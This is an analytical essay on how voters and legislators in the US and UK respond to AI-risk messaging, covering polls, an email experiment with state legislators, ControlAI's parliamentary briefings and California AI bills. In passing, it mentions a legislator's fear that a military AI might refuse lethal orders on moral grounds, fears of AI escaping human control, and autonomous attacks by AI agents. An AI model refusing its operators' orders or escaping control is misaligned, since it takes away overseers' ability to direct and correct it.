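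More people support safety standards than a pause. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% said it was important for the US to establish guardrails, though the term is vague enough that almost anyone could agree. A more specific proposal, to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, had 86% in favour and 9% against.

Pollsters often mention a drawback in this way to see whether support survives it. But most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so for them slower development is a benefit. A question that mentioned higher prices, fewer new medicines or a Chinese lead in AI would be a harder test.

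The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked people to choose between policies, a more demanding test than asking whether they like each one. In June, voters preferred compulsory safety and security standards to every alternative, with negligible differences between the parties. Overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and wrote the questions, so the exact margins warrant some caution, but the AP-NORC and Quinnipiac results are broadly consistent with its findings.

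Competition with China, the main argument against slowing down, seems to matter less to the public than to the White House. Slightly fewer than half of adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Opponents of regulation would try to persuade people that more of one means less of the other, and the poll doesn't show which they would choose if they believed that.

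## How legislators respond to messages about AI

Legislators are harder to study than voters because there are fewer of them, they rarely answer surveys, and what they tell a researcher may differ from what they do. The best experiment on messages about AI avoided some of these problems by emailing legislators and counting how many offices responded.

### An experiment by email

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six randomly chosen messages. The messages contained a story, expert information or, as a control, a plain description of the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one stressing economic and international competition and the other ethics.

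In Schiff and Schiff's account of the study, one story was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom facial recognition software had misidentified, and another was about growing competition between the US and China. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December. The researchers measured engagement by whether an office clicked on a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

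Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. The competition and ethics versions did about equally well. These increases are relative, so their practical size depends on how many control offices engaged. The table shows three hypothetical cases.

| Control offices that engage | With expert information | With a story | Extra offices per 1,000 stories sent |
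|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 7 |
| 5% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 17 |
| 10% | 12.8% | 13.4% | 34 |

Assuming about 2,400 offices received each type of content, a 28% rise would be statistically significant only if at least 4% or 5% of control offices engaged. The first row is therefore probably too low. In the second row, more than nine in ten offices ignore even the best email.

Offices engaged more in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states with little experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff point out that the first pattern is a problem for anyone who wants to help, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most.

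The experiment ended almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none of the messages was about existential risk. Clicking is also very different from voting, and researchers who study lobbying sometimes use outcomes closer to a vote, such as whether a legislator co-sponsors a bill.

The result still suggests that a speaker loses nothing by telling a story, even on a technical subject. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports a similar finding from outreach on a different subject. But Robert Williams's arrest had happened, and in 2021 nobody could tell a true story about AI agents escaping human control, so people who warned about future danger had to rely on expert information or invented scenarios.

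### Public discussion and Congress

Campaigners who can't reach legislators directly may hope to reach them through the public. Schiff's study of tweets from 2017 to 2019 tested whether members of Congress talk more about AI when the public does. He used keywords to sort the tweets into the innovation, ethics and competition frames, then counted them by week.

Interest in AI grew over those years, and any two rising series will look related even if they aren't. Schiff therefore used ARIMA, a time-series method that allows for trends and for the tendency of one week to resemble the last. In effect, he tested whether Congress tweeted unusually heavily in the same weeks as the public. The table shows how congressional tweets changed when public tweets on the same frame rose by one standard deviation.

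| Frame | Usual congressional tweets per week | Extra tweets | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | +22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | +20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | +13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | +4% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a similar rise in congressional tweets was associated with only about 2% more public tweets. Schiff then used vector autoregression, which models the public, Congress and the *New York Times* together and uses data from the previous two weeks instead of the same week. Public attention explained 9% to 10% of the variation in congressional attention, and again only the innovation frame carried over.

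Schiff concludes that Congress follows the public on AI in general and on its economic aspects, but not on ethics or competition. However, the estimates for innovation and ethics differ by only 0.2 tweets, which could easily be due to chance. Judging by the p-values, each estimate has a margin of error of almost 0.4 tweets.

The share of Congress's AI tweets that used the ethics frame rose from almost none to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Legislators must have picked up the subject from somewhere other than the public, perhaps the press, advocacy groups or their own staff. If so, campaigners may be able to put an issue on the agenda without first making it popular.

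Public discussion may not have caused members of Congress to tweet more about AI, since a product launch or a scandal could have prompted both groups to tweet in the same week. The "public" in this study is everyone who used the hashtag #AI, which probably includes many marketers and technology enthusiasts. The whole effect is about one and a half extra tweets a week from a Congress of 535 voting members.

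### How a bipartisan issue becomes partisan

After the email experiment, the same researchers and a colleague invited all 7,355 state legislators to take a survey. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) reports that 129 offices in 44 states answered, or about 2%. Of these, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait. They answered before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that many legislators don't need to see a dangerous system before they accept the case for early rules.

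Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues are. Supporting regulation in general is also easier than agreeing on a particular kind.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Formal government regulation is the best approach | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
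| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error on a gap between the parties is about 18 points. The last three gaps are therefore probably real, but the parties could also differ by a fairly large amount in the first row, where they appear to agree.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four sets of AI rules passed in three states between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy dispute it becomes part of.

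Idaho's 2019 bill dealt with software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias, and some legislators denied that there was any bias to fix. Supporters then stressed transparency instead, and the amended bill, which only opened the software to public inspection, passed a mostly Republican legislature unanimously. The bail industry, which would lose business if software led courts to release more people without bail, helped the bill pass.

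In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made employers report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 rules on insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after insurers and civil rights groups had testified against each other. Its 2022 limits on facial recognition, which covered schools as well as the police, won some Republican votes after six academics had testified, all in favour.

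The researchers studied only rules that passed, so these cases can't show what happens to bills that fail. Still, the cases suggest that a warning about future danger has one advantage, because loss of control is a new problem identified with neither party. The choice of remedy could cancel this advantage. A Republican who fears a rogue AI may still dislike a new federal regulator, whereas both parties may accept a transparency law, one as a first step toward stricter rules and the other as a way to avoid them.

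Who delivers the message also matters. Republicans in the survey placed much more importance than Democrats on listening to companies, but legislators of both parties ranked academics second of seven groups on ethical and social questions. Campaign groups have a harder time. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that the head of the Secure AI Project, which advises legislators of both parties, spent seven years at a foundation backed by a major Democratic donor. A conservative legislator may reject a bill because of that connection without considering the danger.

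### How legislators learn about AI

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes an informal discussion in April 2026 at which members of a House subcommittee raised both present and future dangers. One member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another asked about AI pornography that uses real people's likenesses, and a third feared that a military AI system might refuse to take lethal action on moral grounds.

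Staff do most of the detailed learning, often without the background for it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, who says staff often tell him "my boss wants to do something on AI." They usually have no further instructions.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of technical advice. The office wrote about 750 reports in 23 years, and a board with equal numbers of legislators from each party approved them. Congress closed it in the 1990s, when it cost $22 million a year. A newer team of more than 100 staff at the Government Accountability Office has taken over part of the work.

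Company briefings fill much of the gap. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $6 million. These totals cover all of the companies' lobbying, not only on AI. OpenAI also lobbies the states. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told POLITICO that the company wanted several big states to pass matching laws and so create a national standard in practice.

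Fellowships are another source of expertise. TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship place people with technical training in congressional offices, and Hammond's organisation trains conservative staff. Critics complain that some fellowships have ties to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks the fellowships do good overall, but asks why Congress doesn't hire such people itself.

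State legislators have also taught one another about AI. Future of Privacy Forum (2024) convened a working group of more than 200 of them from over 45 states. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, urged them at a meeting to ban algorithmic discrimination. A legislator's first detailed briefing may therefore come from a company, a civil rights campaigner or someone who fears human extinction, and each would probably start with a different danger.

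### ControlAI's meetings with British parliamentarians

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) is the fullest published account of such briefings. It comes from ControlAI, a group that wants a ban on superintelligence. García Martínez, an adviser to the group, estimates that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems.

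She found it useless to begin by saying that AI could cause extinction, because listeners had no reason to believe her. Instead, she shows them the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its list of signatories. When some reply that technology executives are just promoting their products, she points to signatories with less commercial interest, such as Hinton and Bengio, and to employees who gave up equity to speak out. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks.

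García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, she has mentioned practical steps earlier in her meetings. She noticed few differences between parties. Whether a lawmaker had a background in computer science or a child working in technology seemed to affect the conversation more.

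Staff and MPs who saw an early version of ControlAI's campaign statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. This is good evidence that the word doesn't deter every politician, and it supports campaigners who favour plain speech.

However, the statement commits signatories to less than that word suggests. It says that scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, that superintelligent AI would compromise security, and that the government should keep its promise of binding regulation. Someone can sign it without thinking extinction likely. It doesn't call for a ban, though García Martínez says more signatories now support one.

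lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, including 93 at Westminster. The assessment has two authors, who disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI. About 48.5% of politicians who had not already signed did so after a meeting, up from one in three a year earlier. The briefings may have improved, or later signatories may have felt safer once their colleagues had signed. Politicians with no interest in the subject probably also declined to meet, so the rate would be lower for Parliament as a whole.

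Meetings seem to have produced far more signatures than emails from the public did. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures. The campaign held about 160 meetings in the same period. The emails took few of the group's resources, though, and may have made some MPs more willing to meet.

MPs' signatures have not yet led to a law. In March 2026, eleven MPs supported an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the House had not considered it when lgonza wrote. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has also introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prevent superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law.

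British governments write most of the laws that Parliament passes. A backbench MP's signature can put pressure on a minister, but the minister decides whether to draft a bill. AI companies have much better access to ministers than ControlAI does. lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI.

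### What politicians and their staff say in surveys

Recent surveys of national legislators about AI risk are scarce. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% of British MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for society. That survey predates nearly all of ControlAI's work, so it can't show whether ControlAI's briefings changed opinion in Parliament.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most of the Americans it surveyed expected systems resembling AGI within a few years, and a sizable minority feared that people would lose control of AI. These respondents advise legislators, but they may be more worried than the average member of Congress because their work involves thinking about threats.

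Surveys of congressional staff have mostly asked about politics. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of aides in one survey wanted a mixture of federal and state rules on AI. Aides from the two parties barely differed on this question, despite the president's push to override state laws.

Staff doubted that Congress would pass such rules soon. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey by Punchbowl News, 43% thought Congress was likely to pass online protections for children before the end of its term, but only 11% expected a federal AI framework. Two years earlier, 13% of staff told Punchbowl News that Congress would probably pass AI regulation in 2024, but it did not. The gap in the 2026 survey suggests that staff find harm to children an easier subject to legislate on, though the protections for children cover much more than AI.

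### Child-safety bills and frontier-model bills

Congress has passed at least one law about harm AI already causes. The Take It Down Act of 2025 bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, and makes websites remove them within 48 hours. The House passed it 409 to 2. No bill on frontier models has passed either chamber.

This comparison favours present harms, but removing an image costs a website little, while a frontier-model law could delay a product worth billions of dollars. California offers a fairer comparison, because its governor considered a milder and a stricter bill on each subject within about a year.

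| Subject | Milder bill | Stricter bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | SB 53, on transparency: signed in September 2025 | SB 1047, on safety duties: vetoed in September 2024 |
| Children and chatbots | SB 243, on suicide protocols and reminders that the user is talking to AI: signed in October 2025 | AB 1064, which would have barred children from many companion chatbots: vetoed in October 2025 |

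In both cases, Newsom signed the bill that companies could comply with fairly easily and vetoed the one that might have kept a product off the market. Four bills and one governor are too few to establish a rule, but here the strictness of a bill predicted his decision better than the type of danger it addressed.

Most AI bills fail, whatever their subject. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports that states enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced in 2025, and that only 26 of the new laws, about 2% of the bills introduced, directly regulated AI companies. Legislators introduced even more bills in 2026, but a campaign that counts introduced bills as successes will greatly overestimate its influence.

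Some legislators work on both present harm and future danger. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have sponsored the GUARD Act, which would protect children from chatbots, and a bill to evaluate the most advanced AI, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). This is some evidence against the distraction hypothesis in the choice of what to legislate on, where it matters most. It doesn't show how the senators divide their time, or whether one bill would have moved faster without the other.

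Concern for children has also protected laws about future danger. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had turned against a compromise version partly because she feared the compromise would weaken protections for children. If the proposal had become law, it could also have blocked or delayed SB 53.

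Campaigners in Utah combined present harm and future danger in one message. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* quotes the Secure AI Project, which supports a state bill, HB 286, as a way of "protecting children and the public" from severe harm by advanced AI. The group claims that 91% of voters in each party support the bill. This message may win over legislators who care about only one of the two dangers, but it also gives opponents more to object to.

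The attacks by AI agents in summer 2026 were a present example of what had been discussed as a future danger. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes how they drew proposals from both parties, and how OpenAI contacted congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to act. As with public opinion, nobody can separate the attacks' effect on legislators from the effect of other events that autumn.
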